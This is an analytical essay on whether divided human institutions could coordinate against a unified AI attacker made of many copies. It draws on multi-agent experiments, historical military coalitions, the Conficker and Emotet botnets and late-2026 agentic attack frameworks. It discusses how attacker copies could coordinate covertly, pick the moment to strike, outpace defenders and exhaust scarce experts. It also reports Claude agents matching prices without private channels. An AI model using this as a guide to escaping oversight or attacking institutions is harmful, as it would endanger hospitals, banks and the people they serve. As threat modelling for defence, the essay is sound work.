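Tessera and colleagues found that teams of different AI models made more progress on ordinary tasks than teams of identical ones, but coordinated less well. If a hospital, a bank and a grid operator each buy AI systems from a different supplier, those systems may work together less smoothly than an attacker's copies of one model.

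### When copies fail together

Similarity helps copies predict one another. When Anthropic had several Claude agents compete as sellers and removed every private channel between them, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

But copies in the same situation also make the same mistakes. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 copies independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, copies sharing a limited computer system all tried to get ahead by submitting requests many times a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

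This makes a large number of copies less valuable than it looks. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into the bank and a hundred try independently, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If all hundred make the same choices, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If they behave identically in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the chance is about 55 per cent. Identical behaviour also helps defenders, because a measure that stops one copy may stop them all.

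Some researchers expect a different kind of failure from advanced AI, in which its actions serve no consistent goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates the two kinds with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency from one attempt to the next. Suppose copies of two models estimate when the hospital will restart its records system. The first model's estimates are two hours late on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, so their mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. The second model's are one hour late on average, with a standard deviation of two hours, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging a hundred independent estimates reduces variance but not bias, so the first model's error falls only to 4.01, while the second's falls to 1.04. An attacker with many copies can therefore correct erratic judgement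 when it has time to compare their answers, but it can't average incompatible actions they have already taken.

Anthropic found that copies of a model behave alike, but its examples mostly concern copies that started in the same situation. In a simplified test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew. Both findings could apply to an AI attacker, because its copies would each see different things during a long operation. They could behave too similarly at first and become too incoherent later.

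### Whether unity would arrive gradually

The researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that AI systems are unlikely to merge suddenly into one agent. He expects their ability to coordinate to increase gradually. Power would then also concentrate among them gradually, and people could notice the trend and pull back before the harm became extreme. Barnett also expects humans to hand over control when AI systems coordinate only modestly better than people do, so humans would never have to defend against a perfectly unified group. He adds that agents with different values tend to develop laws and trade because these usually serve them better than war.

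Critics reply that even if AI systems improve gradually, sufficiently advanced ones could eventually act as a single agent, and that this would not require unlimited ability to coordinate. The weakness of today's systems does not prove that later ones will be weak.

Steady improvement can also produce sudden jumps in overall success. If an operation needs ten handovers between copies and all must succeed, an 80 per cent success rate per handover gives the operation an 11 per cent chance of success. That chance rises to 60 per cent if each handover succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and to 90 per cent if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's hidden-facts test shows a similar gap: Mythos 5 scored about 85 per cent, and no other tested model scored above 36.

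People would notice the trend only if somebody measured it. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent tests in developers' reports on new models: a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated competition between vending businesses. Barnett's argument that people would have time to react is much stronger if such testing becomes routine.

### What better models would not change

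Better models could learn to request missing facts, carry out what they commit to, and combine the information they receive. They would still have to move information between machines, sometimes while avoiding detection.

Distance is the least important obstacle to coordination, because a signal in optical fibre travels halfway round the Earth in about a tenth of a second, while a coalition takes hours to get its members' consent.

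Bandwidth matters more if copies pass on their full working state. Suppose that state takes up 0.3 megabytes per token and a copy has read 100,000 tokens, so the state is 30 gigabytes. Sending it over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second takes four minutes. If every copy that has the state keeps passing it on, a thousand other copies can have it after 40 minutes. Inside a data centre with links a hundred times faster, the same process takes 24 seconds. Patel's firm could share knowledge freely within its own buildings, but an attacker spread across rented or stolen machines would often have to rely on written summaries.

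Merging experience is harder than copying it. If a thousand copies of an AI have each read 100,000 different tokens, they have read 100 million in total. A central copy that can consider one million tokens at a time can fit the full records of only ten copies. It must rely on summaries of the rest, which may omit important details, or spend time on further training.

The need for secrecy could slow the attacker most. In the earlier comparison, 268 million copies combined their reports in 29 seconds using Radner's tree, while twelve institutions needed five hours. If each copy can safely make contact only once an hour, the 28 rounds of pairing take 28 hours. The attacker can cut this to about three and a half hours, most of it waiting, by using three layers in which each copy in the middle combines about 645 reports. Its speed advantage over the institutions still falls from about 600 to one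 to less than two to one, even though the copies think as fast as before.

How much performance real agents would sacrifice for security is unknown, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this trade-off as an open question for agents that communicate freely in ordinary language. The hourly limit stops applying once the attacker no longer needs to hide, so secrecy slows its preparations more than its final assault. Even then, the hospital can disconnect the network where a copy is running. That copy has to keep following its last instructions, and it can't learn that the attacker has postponed the power cut.

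## How coalitions have fared against single opponents in war

Nobody has fought a war against a hostile AI system, but coalitions have often fought a single state with one government and one army. Division alone has not been enough to make them lose. France beat a series of coalitions between 1792 and 1809, but later coalitions overthrew Napoleon in 1814 and defeated Germany in 1918 and 1945. Each of these later coalitions changed its command arrangements during the war.

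### Napoleon's enemies before and after the Trachenberg plan

For years, France's enemies rarely all fought at once. The reference site EGO lists separate wars in 1805, 1806–07 and 1809. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806, as Sked notes in *Austria, Prussia and the Wars of Liberation, 1813-1814*, so it missed the war of 1805 and entered the next one after Napoleon had already beaten Austria. In 1809 Austria fought without Prussia or Russia. An AI attacker would have the same advantage if it could finish attacking a hospital before a bank realized it was also a target.

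Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, and Prussia changed sides the following February. The new Russian and Prussian coalition was still badly organized. According to *Complexity in Coalition Operations* (Turner, 2003), the coalition's nominal commander, General Wittgenstein, had no authority over two Russian forces that Tsar Alexander I controlled himself, and the Tsar sometimes sent them orders without telling Wittgenstein. When Wittgenstein ordered his troops to gather near Leipzig, the Tsar thought the position too dangerous and sent a general to change the orders. Napoleon beat the allies at Lützen on 2 May 1813.

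Turner blames the defeat partly on this interference, but the allies were also outnumbered. They had about 101,000 men in the area to Napoleon's 200,000. By the evening of the battle, 80,000 of them faced 110,000 French. Even if all 18,000 Russians farther east had joined in, Napoleon would still have had more troops.

Napoleon could not follow up his victory. Sked cites an estimate that 17,000 of his cavalrymen had no horses when the campaign began, and the shortage helped persuade him to accept an armistice that summer. During the armistice, the allies agreed on a plan at Trachenberg, in Silesia, on 12 July. According to History of War's *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, each of three armies would avoid fighting Napoleon in person, threaten his supply lines and attack his marshals. If he turned on one army, it would retreat while the others advanced.

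This plan suited a coalition with poor communications. The armies were far apart and had no telegraph, so a commander who waited for instructions would have received them too late. Under the plan, he mainly had to find out whether Napoleon was in front of him. Within about four weeks after fighting resumed in August, the allies had defeated four of Napoleon's commanders separately, although they panicked when Napoleon himself appeared at Dresden. In October they beat him at Leipzig.

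The coalition against Napoleon had little in common beyond opposing him. Gordon Craig's lecture on the alliance, reprinted in Borowski's *The Harmon Memorial Lectures in Military History, 1959-1987* (1988), describes the difficulties of its supreme commander, the Austrian Prince Schwarzenberg. Three monarchs stayed at or near his headquarters and had their own advisers criticize his plans. The Tsar kept control of the Russian troops in Schwarzenberg's own army. The king of Prussia hinted to his generals that they should avoid battle, because further losses would weaken Prussia in the peace talks. Sweden's crown prince, Bernadotte, who commanded the northern army, mainly wanted Norway. Schwarzenberg wrote that he was surrounded by "feeble-minded people, fools of every description". Craig credits his patience but thinks fear of Napoleon did more to hold the alliance together.

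The plan's contribution is hard to judge because Austria joined the war the same summer. The allies had half as many men as Napoleon in the spring, but about 570,000 to his 442,000 in the autumn. Sked argues that only Austria's contribution made Napoleon's overthrow possible, and the troop numbers fit his explanation at least as well as one that credits the plan.

The plan also worked because Napoleon could be in only one place, so the allies could avoid him and fight his marshals, who were weaker commanders. An attacker made of AI copies could have its best commander on every front. The allies could also retreat, which a hospital under attack cannot do without abandoning its patients.

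### The Western Front before and after Foch

Britain and France had more in common in 1914 than the allies of 1813 did, but they had no common commander. The British war minister, Lord Kitchener, told Sir John French, who led the British troops in France, that his command was "entirely an independent one". The French commander, Joseph Joffre, thought he had authority over both armies. According to *Practice Makes Perfect for Battlefield Coalitions* (Cappella Zielinski and Grauer, 2022), the resulting argument delayed the counter-attack on the Marne that September and gave the Germans more time to prepare their defences.

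Sir John French accepted Joffre's direction during the battle and took back his independence afterwards. At Ypres that autumn, British and French troops were so intermixed that neither army could give an order without the other's approval. The arrangement worked, partly because the two headquarters were in constant contact. The allies then fought for more than three years without a single commander, so divided command alone did not lose them the war.

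In November 1917 the Allies created the Supreme War Council to coordinate strategy. The coalition included more than fifteen nations by then, according to ABMC's *The Founding of the Supreme War Council in World War I* (2017). 1914-1918-online's *Supreme War Council* explains that David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, also wanted the council because he mistrusted his own commander, Sir Douglas Haig, over the huge British losses on the Somme and at Ypres. The council did not command the armies, and it spent much of its time on shipping and supplies.

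On 21 March 1918 the Germans attacked and drove the British back. Roads to the Great War's *100 Years Ago Foch in Lead* (2018) describes how General Pétain, commander of the French army, sent reinforcements slowly and gave priority to defending Paris. Each army was protecting itself, and a gap threatened to open between them.

Haig, who had lost the most from the old arrangement, called for a conference. On 26 March, at Doullens, the British and French governments appointed General Ferdinand Foch to coordinate the armies, without first consulting the Americans, Belgians or Italians. *Abbeville Conference* reports that Foch received strategic direction of operations a week later and became commander-in-chief on 14 April. The coalition had taken five days to agree on a coordinator and 24 to give him the full title.

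Foch could now decide where to send reserves and when to attack. The national commanders kept tactical control and could appeal to their governments if they thought his orders endangered their armies. The American commander, John Pershing, had refused to let the British and French distribute his divisions along their lines. He gave way during the crisis, but got assurances that the divisions would return to American command as soon as possible.

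Morey (2018), in *Successful Military Coalitions*, credits the unified command with using the allied forces better and ending the war quickly, but accepts that American reinforcements mattered. Germany was closer to exhaustion than the Allied leaders knew, which is a reason to doubt that Foch's appointment was the main cause of victory. According to McCrae, in *Coalition Strategy and the End of the First World War*, Germany's request for an armistice in October surprised those leaders, who were planning a campaign for 1919. The strongest evidence for unified command is that it stopped the two armies from separating in the spring.

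### Shared command in the Second World War

Early in 1942, within weeks of America's entry into the Second World War, Britain and the United States set up the Combined Chiefs of Staff, a committee in Washington of the heads of both countries' armed services or their representatives. It planned strategy and allocated troops and shipping under the authority of Roosevelt and Churchill. In Europe and the Mediterranean, it gave orders to a single commander for all British and American forces.

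The two governments still disagreed. Churchill wanted to invade the Balkans, partly to limit Soviet influence there after the war, and the Americans thought this would do little harm to Germany. In Morey's account, the argument ended largely because General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, refused to release landing craft from the invasion of France. His position allowed him to refuse, but Morey adds that it helped that the landing craft were American. A supreme commander from a smaller member of the coalition might have lost the argument.

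Below that level the armies stayed separate, each with its own regulations and promotions. The Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army, did not belong to the Combined Chiefs and fought no significant battle alongside British or American troops. So in the coalition that defeated Germany, Britain and the United States coordinated closely with each other but very little with the Soviet Union.

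Germany was also a poor example of a unified opponent, because it and Japan often followed policies that harmed each other. On the eastern front, Germany had to keep its Hungarian and Romanian allies apart. When a Romanian unit moved in behind a Hungarian one, the Hungarian commander threatened to turn his troops around to face it.

A simpler explanation for the Allies' victory is that they had larger populations and economies. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions*, which estimates a model of disputes between coalitions, finds that a coalition's strength does not equal the sum of its members' strength because of free riding and rivalry. It also finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter most to a country's military effectiveness. If so, an alliance with enough people and wealth can still win even when free riding and rivalry waste much of its strength.

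### What the statistics add

These three coalitions all won, so they cannot show how often division leads to defeat. In 1948 several Arab states planned a joint attack on Israel from different directions, but the plan broke down before the fighting started, and Israel faced a series of separate attacks. Morey attributes the coalition's defeat to poor coordination, although Israel's army also grew quickly during the war.

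Coalitions do better in larger samples of wars. Morey (2016), in *Military coalitions and the outcome of interstate wars*, studied wars between 1816 and 2007 and found that coalitions were more likely to win than states fighting outside one. His 2018 paper examines whether the type of command matters, using data on 188 warring sides since 1816 and dividing the large wars into separate theatres. The table gives his model's predicted chance of victory with the balance of power, the number of states, the number of democracies and who attacked first held equal.

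| Command | What the members share | Coalitions | Predicted chance of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | No joint plan | – | 21% |
| Independent | A plan, which each carries out alone | 3 | 33% |
| Joint | A committee of commanders | 10 | 49% |
| Unified | One commander for operations | 17 | 63% |

The difference between no coalition and a unified command is statistically significant, but the difference at any single step up the table could be due to chance. Only three coalitions had independent commands, and the model assumes that every step has the same effect on the odds. When Morey dropped that assumption, the estimates for independent and joint commands fell and became less certain, while the advantage of unified command remained.

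He also classified coalitions by the closest integration they reached, so the Allies on the Western Front count as unified even though they fought for more than three and a half years before appointing Foch. A coalition that loses in six weeks has no time to appoint a joint commander. Part of the association may therefore arise because surviving coalitions had more time to unify, rather than because unifying helped them survive.

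Morey's model suggests that adding a member also reduces a coalition's odds of victory, by 37 per cent if everything else stays the same. If the new member is a democracy, the odds rise by 38 per cent instead. Each step towards unified command roughly doubles the odds. By these estimates, with no democracies involved, a coalition does better than a single state of equal power if it has at most five members under unified command, or at most two under independent commands. The estimates are too imprecise to set a size limit for any real coalition, but they fit the earlier finding that the form of consent can matter more than the number of parties.

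Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, seem to contradict this. Using wars and lesser military disputes from 1816 to 2000, they found that states with larger coalitions were more likely to win, and that coalition size accounted for most of the advantage usually credited to democracy. The two results can both be true, because a new ally normally brings troops and money. Morey's model holds the balance of power fixed, so it mostly measures the effect of having one more government to consult.

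Coalitions have a less favourable record in battles than in wars. Cappella Zielinski and Grauer examined 492 major battles between 1900 and 2003. Coalitions won almost 54 per cent of theirs, and armies fighting alone won 45 per cent. But coalitions without American forces won slightly less often than lone armies, by a margin small enough to be chance. Coalitions won nearly 60 per cent of their battles if at least two members had recently fought together, and 40 per cent if not. Those with American forces, or made up only of democracies, did well with or without such experience.

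In an earlier article, *Organizing for performance*, Cappella Zielinski and Grauer (2020) argued that no single command structure is best, and that a coalition fights well if its structure suits the size of each partner's contribution and discourages members from leaving the work to others. Their evidence comes from case studies of Anglo-French operations in the First World War and Axis operations in the Second, so it supports their explanation but does not measure how much a better structure improves performance.

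Weitsman (2014), in *Waging war*, studied American-led operations from the Gulf War of 1991 to Libya in 2011 and argued that badly designed alliance institutions sometimes hold their members back. She also linked a coalition's cohesion more to its members' interests than to its institutions, which is close to Craig's view of the alliance against Napoleon. An AI system might unite its opponents in the same way if it threatened all of them, but perhaps not if it offered the bank a separate settlement.

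### Who chooses the war

States usually have some choice about joining a war, and they prefer to join when they expect to win. This can make coalitions look more effective than they are. Suppose states fight a hundred wars, and without allies they would have a 70 per cent chance of winning in fifty of them and a 20 per cent chance in the rest. If allies join only the promising wars and contribute nothing, coalitions will win 70 per cent of the time and lone states 20 per cent. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that allies more than triple the chance of victory.

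Prussia and several smaller German states, for example, left Napoleon after his disaster in Russia had already reduced his chances of winning. Some of the coalition's success in 1813 therefore caused its growth rather than resulting from it.

Selection can also work against coalitions by leaving them with harder wars than average. A state may avoid attacking a coalition that would easily beat it, and a coalition may form only because the enemy is too strong for anyone to face alone. Morey's 2016 study reports that the coalition advantage remains after statistical corrections for selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why states join coalitions.

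A coalition attacked by an AI system could not choose whether to enter the war. The attacker would choose when to start it, and a competent one would wait until it expected to win. In Morey's 2018 model, the side that starts a war has about four times the other side's odds of victory, other things being equal. That advantage is about as large as the difference between having no coalition and having one with a joint command. The record of coalitions in wars they chose to enter therefore overstates how well they would do in a war that an AI attacker chose to start.

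### Short wars and growing attackers

The winning coalitions all had time to correct their mistakes. Russia and Prussia had more than three months between Lützen and the next campaign, largely because Napoleon needed horses and agreed to an armistice, and the Western Allies had years. An AI attacker that was winning would have little reason to accept an armistice. If the contest lasted days, the defenders would have to fight with the arrangements they started with. For members that had never worked together, the 40 per cent record of inexperienced coalitions would be a better guide than the 54 per cent average.

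Time also favoured the coalitions because their opponents ran short of resources. Napoleon had grown stronger by conquest, and for years he filled his armies with men from the countries he controlled, but those men could change sides. Schwarzenberg had fought for Napoleon in Russia the year before he led the coalition, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Leipzig*, and Bernadotte had been one of Napoleon's marshals. If a war goes badly for an AI attacker, the computers it has taken over will not change sides, although their owners may be able to disconnect them.

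An attacker that keeps growing changes the value of a coalition's larger resources. Suppose the coalition starts with R times the attacker's resources and does not grow, while the attacker doubles every T days. The attacker draws level after

T × log₂R

days. With a hundredfold lead, that is 6.6 doublings. If poor coordination wastes half of what the coalition has, its effective lead falls to fifty and it loses one doubling. Against an attacker that doubles every month, even this much waste costs the coalition only one month out of six and a half.

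Waiting to get organized can do far more harm. After the German attack of March 1918, the Allies took 24 days to make Foch commander-in-chief. In that time, an attacker that doubled every month would grow by about three-quarters, and one that doubled every week would grow almost elevenfold. A coalition that started out a hundred times as strong as the second attacker would still be about nine times as strong. An attacker that doubled every day would catch up with it in less than a week.

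## What cyber defence coalitions have achieved

On the evening of 20 November 2008, computers infected with Conficker began trying to break into a monitoring system at the research institute SRI. Conficker was a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that attacked Windows computers. The number of infected computers trying to break in rose from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000 an hour in fifteen hours, doubling roughly every three hours. Within three months, firms that normally compete had formed a coalition against the worm. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reconstructs the coalition's work from interviews with 15 of its members.

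The rapid doubling did not last. In late December SRI put the total at 1 to 1.5 million infected computers, which the worm would have passed in little more than a day at its early pace. It had presumably run out of unprotected machines it could easily reach. Microsoft had released a patch on 23 October, four weeks before the worm appeared, which protected computers from the first version. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January.

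### Blocking the worm's instructions

The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines under one person's or group's control. Every day, each computer calculated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names and checked them all for instructions. Defenders could have shut down a single web address, but the worm's author, whom nobody has publicly identified, could send new instructions by registering any one of the 250 names. Encryption prevented anyone else who registered a name from taking over the botnet.

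Researchers soon worked out the calculation, so they could predict every name the worm would try on any future day and register it first. The security firm FireEye had used this method in late 2008 against another botnet, Srizbi. FireEye kept Srizbi's controllers out for about two weeks, but then it ran short of money and the controllers took the botnet back.

The domain names in Conficker's first version ended in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz, and three companies ran the registries for all five. A second version, released in late December, added .cn, .ws and .cc. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009. A week later, many of the people the effort needed happened to meet in Atlanta at a conference on threats to the domain name system. On 12 February, twelve weeks after the worm appeared, the coalition announced its existence. By then it had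 registered every name the worm would use for the next ten days.

Two expected obstacles turned out to be small. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, had never been asked to waive its registration fees before, but it agreed. Members had also worried about China, but its registry agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked all the names. It kept its own data on infected machines, and sharing data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

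The author was watching, and within days of the announcement released a new variant that could receive updates without using domain names. Another version followed around the end of February. It was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under 116 different endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group now needed help from registries in more than a hundred countries and had less than three weeks to get it.

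ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, so it used whatever contacts it had. Some registries wanted to check their country's rules first. Some wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated. According to the Rendon Group, a few registries had said their national rules did not allow the blocking, but the coalition blocked all the names on 1 April, and nothing happened that day.

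### How complete the blocking had to be

Blocking 250 names a day was a severe form of weakest-link defence, because every infected computer tried all 250 and one missed name was enough to reach the whole botnet. Over 30 days the group had to block 7,500 names. If each registration independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of success, the group would have only a 47 per cent chance of getting through the month without a miss. A miss mattered only if the botnet's author noticed it, but the author could check the same list.

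In March the group missed two or three names (the Rendon Group gives both figures), mostly through human error. Nearly a million computers moved to the newer version despite the blocking effort, some of them before the misses that the Rendon Group dates to 10 and 17 March.

The newer version gave the defenders two hundred times as many names to block, but each name they missed would let the author reach far fewer machines. An infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, chosen at random, so one unblocked name would reach about 1 per cent of the machines in a day. The author would have needed a hundred unblocked names to reach 63 per cent. The coalition therefore depended less on its least cooperative member, because a small country's registry could refuse to block names without letting the author reach the whole botnet. The coalition still could not ignore such gaps, since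 one unblocked name a day for a month would reach about a quarter of the machines.

Some members of the coalition thought the 50,000 names were a decoy to use up the defenders' time. The coalition had brought more than a hundred countries together to block updates through those names, but the newer version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, which no registry could prevent. In early April the malware's author used this second route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it. This addition deleted itself on 3 May.

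### What the group left undone

A year after the worm appeared, its first two versions were still on between five and thirteen million computers. Members of the group called the clean-up an "absolute failure" or said they had barely touched it. Each infected machine's owner and internet provider could clean it, but a botnet mostly endangers other people. Some security firms were paid to clean up particular providers' networks, but nobody paid for cleaning up the internet as a whole.

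Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the group, complained that a Canadian law against running programs on other people's computers without permission stopped researchers from releasing software to disable the worm.

The group had to keep blocking domain names until infected computers were cleaned up. ICANN (2010) described a containment period of nearly a year, and the group was still registering names after that. National registries wanted to know how long they would have to continue, and some eventually stopped blocking the newer version's names. Several members said they should have prepared for a long campaign from the start. One delayed a six-month task because nobody expected the coalition to last that long.

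The group ran by consensus, and most members were volunteers with other jobs. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some feared that the worm's author was among them. About a dozen people took over the main decisions, and specialist subgroups handled analysis, registration and data. This structure resembles the central hub with deputies that Bolton and Dewatripont's model favours, but the group adopted it only after messages had piled up. The subgroups sometimes failed to tell one another what they were doing. Several members thought that two or three paid staff could have prevented some errors.

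The members' attention was scarce too. They disagreed about whether the same people could have handled two threats of this size at once. One was sure they would have found a way, and another was sure they would not. A third thought they had already faced two at once, and that the criminal botnet Zeus had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker. An attacker with many copies of itself could exploit this by running several campaigns that the same few experts would have to counter.

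Nearly all the members interviewed thought the group had kept the botnet's author from using it for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and they reviewed the study's draft. The author may have wanted only to rent out the machines, or the publicity may have deterred him. The case is good evidence that rivals in many countries can carry out a shared task within weeks, but weaker evidence that doing so averted a disaster.

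### Emotet's removal and return

Police have powers that the Conficker group lacked, and they used them against Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented to install other malware. German investigators began work on it in August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, coordinated by the European agencies Europol and Eurojust, took control of its servers. German police used those servers to send the infected computers an update that removed Emotet that April, a clean-up the Conficker group had wanted but could not carry out.

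Emotet was back by November, spreading through machines already infected with another botnet, TrickBot. Police had worked for almost two and a half years to remove it, and it was gone for less than ten months. The operation still protected potential victims during that time, but rebuilding Emotet took much less time than dismantling it. An AI attacker that kept copies of itself outside the seized servers could presumably return even faster.

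### Minutes inside a network

Criminals now move through networks much faster than these coalitions worked. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells security software, reported that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to "break out" in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) defines breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system in the same network. The 2025 average was 65 per cent faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one case, the intruder began copying data out within four minutes.

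These figures are based on intrusions observed by a single vendor, which has a commercial interest in showing that attacks are fast. They also cover all kinds of criminals, most of whom were presumably not using autonomous agents. But even if the true average were twice as long, no coalition in this record could have intervened before the intruder reached a second machine.

A coalition would not normally need to act within the 29 minutes, because that limit applies to the hospital's own decisions. The coalition has longer, until the intruder tries the same method on the next hospital.

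How soon attackers strike unpatched systems after a patch is released also matters to a coalition. Conficker took four weeks, although other attackers had been using the same flaw since before the patch existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, and at five days for those exploited in 2023. AI agents have since sped up the search for weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in November 2026 that such agents could find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

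### The alerts of late 2026

The tools behind the AI-enabled attacks of autumn 2026 are called agentic offensive frameworks. They direct AI agents through the stages of a break-in, and were originally built for security teams to test their own defences. The best known is ARTEX. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance tests, have been linked to such frameworks.

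Italy's cybersecurity agency described a campaign in which a coordinating agent assigned tasks and checked the results, while five others gathered information, mapped targets, found weaknesses, broke in and kept access. Working in parallel and without human help, they compromised large numbers of systems within hours. They also used breached machines to reach others that had no direct internet connection. The six agents followed one plan, so this is a small example of a unified attacker, though people chose to launch the campaign. The coordinator does not seem to have slowed the agents much, perhaps because they needed little agreement to break into many separate systems.

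The defenders' public response took weeks. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September and published its advice on 24 November. Switzerland and Germany issued statements the same week, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed with an alert dated 30 November. On 5 December the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to campaigns that had begun by October. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI also wanted organizations to contain such attacks automatically but have a person approve payments.

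The FBI had warned about ARTEX in November, and agencies may have told some victims privately, so these dates exaggerate how long defenders went without information. A list of addresses is useful only until the attacker moves to new ones. The agencies did pool their work on other advice, which stays useful for longer. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) includes a contribution from Canada's cyber agency and directs readers to guidance by the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft.

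All this advice rests on the finding that the attacks are faster and broader but not new in kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA also recommends familiar measures, all of which a hospital can take by itself: taking systems off the public internet where possible, installing patches promptly, using logins that resist phishing, dividing up networks and naming people who may carry out approved containment steps.

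This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that divided defenders are bound to lose. If most victims could have kept the attacker out alone, better coordination was not the main thing they lacked. Some of the measures are disruptive, however, even for an institution acting alone. Canada's government warned that it might take public web pages and services offline while it installed patches.

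The finding may not hold for long. The frameworks are easy to detect because they make so many attempts, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. David Chismon, one of its technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. In December the agency followed its November advice with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organization.

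### Giving defenders the stronger model first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and open-source maintainers early access to its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. This helps with writing patches, the best-shot part of the defence.

Installing patches everywhere remains a weakest-link task. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects AI to uncover so many old flaws so quickly that they will cause a "patch wave". The Record quotes him advising organizations to prepare for a rush of updates across every layer of their technology. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. If a model finds a thousand flaws and a hospital can safely install ten patches a week, it will install the last one almost two years after the first. Early access protects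 the hospital most if software companies release the most urgent patches first and install them automatically where they can.

Britain is also planning a joint defence, called Cyber Shield, that would use AI agents. The accountancy body ICAEW describes it as a government blueprint for "national-scale, collaborative agentic cyber defence". Cyber Shield is meant to find and fix risks across the country, and would do some of the reading and comparing that separate organizations now do.

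### Why firms hesitate to share

A firm that reports an attack helps others but takes most of the risk itself. Its customers may sue or leave, a regulator may open an investigation, and a competitor may learn about its systems. Even public bodies are guarded about attacks. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not disclose how many federal agencies the new frameworks had hit.

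Members of the Conficker group had some less obvious reasons to be cautious about cooperating. Data about infected computers was valuable because a security firm could use it to sell services to the computers' owners, and a criminal could use it to choose victims. The members therefore kept their data at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a mostly neutral site, under agreements about who could use it. Some worried that cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law. Others hesitated to help the police because they might have to testify about how they had handled evidence.

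Most members who commented on sharing information with the US government said they received none in return. They were also annoyed to find their research repeated word for word in classified briefings without credit. Unattributed copies could make an early, unchecked finding look as if a second source had confirmed it. In a coalition of twelve, if one hospital's report was mistaken and the other eleven members repeated it without naming the source, the error might look like strong evidence.

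In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share threat data with one another or with the federal government. Congress has been renewing the Act through short-term extensions, and the current one ends on 11 December 2026. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported on 8 December that the House had introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again, and that the Act had already lapsed a handful of times in two years.

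Few people in the dispute object to information sharing itself. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal of the law, and Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that companies wanted ten years. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). As in the model where every member must agree, one person whose consent is necessary can delay an arrangement that nearly everyone else wants.

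If the Act lapsed, sharing would probably slow but not stop. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress for an extension, but these groups would benefit from legal protection whatever its effect on security. The Conficker group formed six years before the Act and relied on people who already knew one another. This worked quickly for the first few dozen members but less well for the hundreds who followed. A hospital without such contacts depends more on its lawyers, who will be more cautious when the law may expire within days.

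Reporting also has to be easy. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the FBI's new Countershift programme, which aims, among other things, to get news of a possible intrusion to people who can respond immediately. A simpler form may help a technician who wants to report an intrusion at night, but it does not change a lawyer's advice against reporting.

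### Which tasks needed a coalition

The tasks in these cases varied widely in how many parties had to act:

| Task | Who had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Closing known weaknesses | Each organization alone | Many did not, in 2008 and again in 2026 |
| Working out how Conficker chose its names | One capable team, which then published | Done within weeks for the 50,000-name version |
| Blocking those names | Registries in over a hundred countries | Largely successful, but the author had another route |
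| Cleaning infected computers | Millions of owners and their internet providers | At least five million still infected after a year |
| Seizing Emotet's servers | Authorities in eight countries | Over two years of work, and a return within ten months |
| Recognizing separate break-ins as one campaign | Several victims and an agency that sees their reports | Public warnings weeks after the attacks increased |

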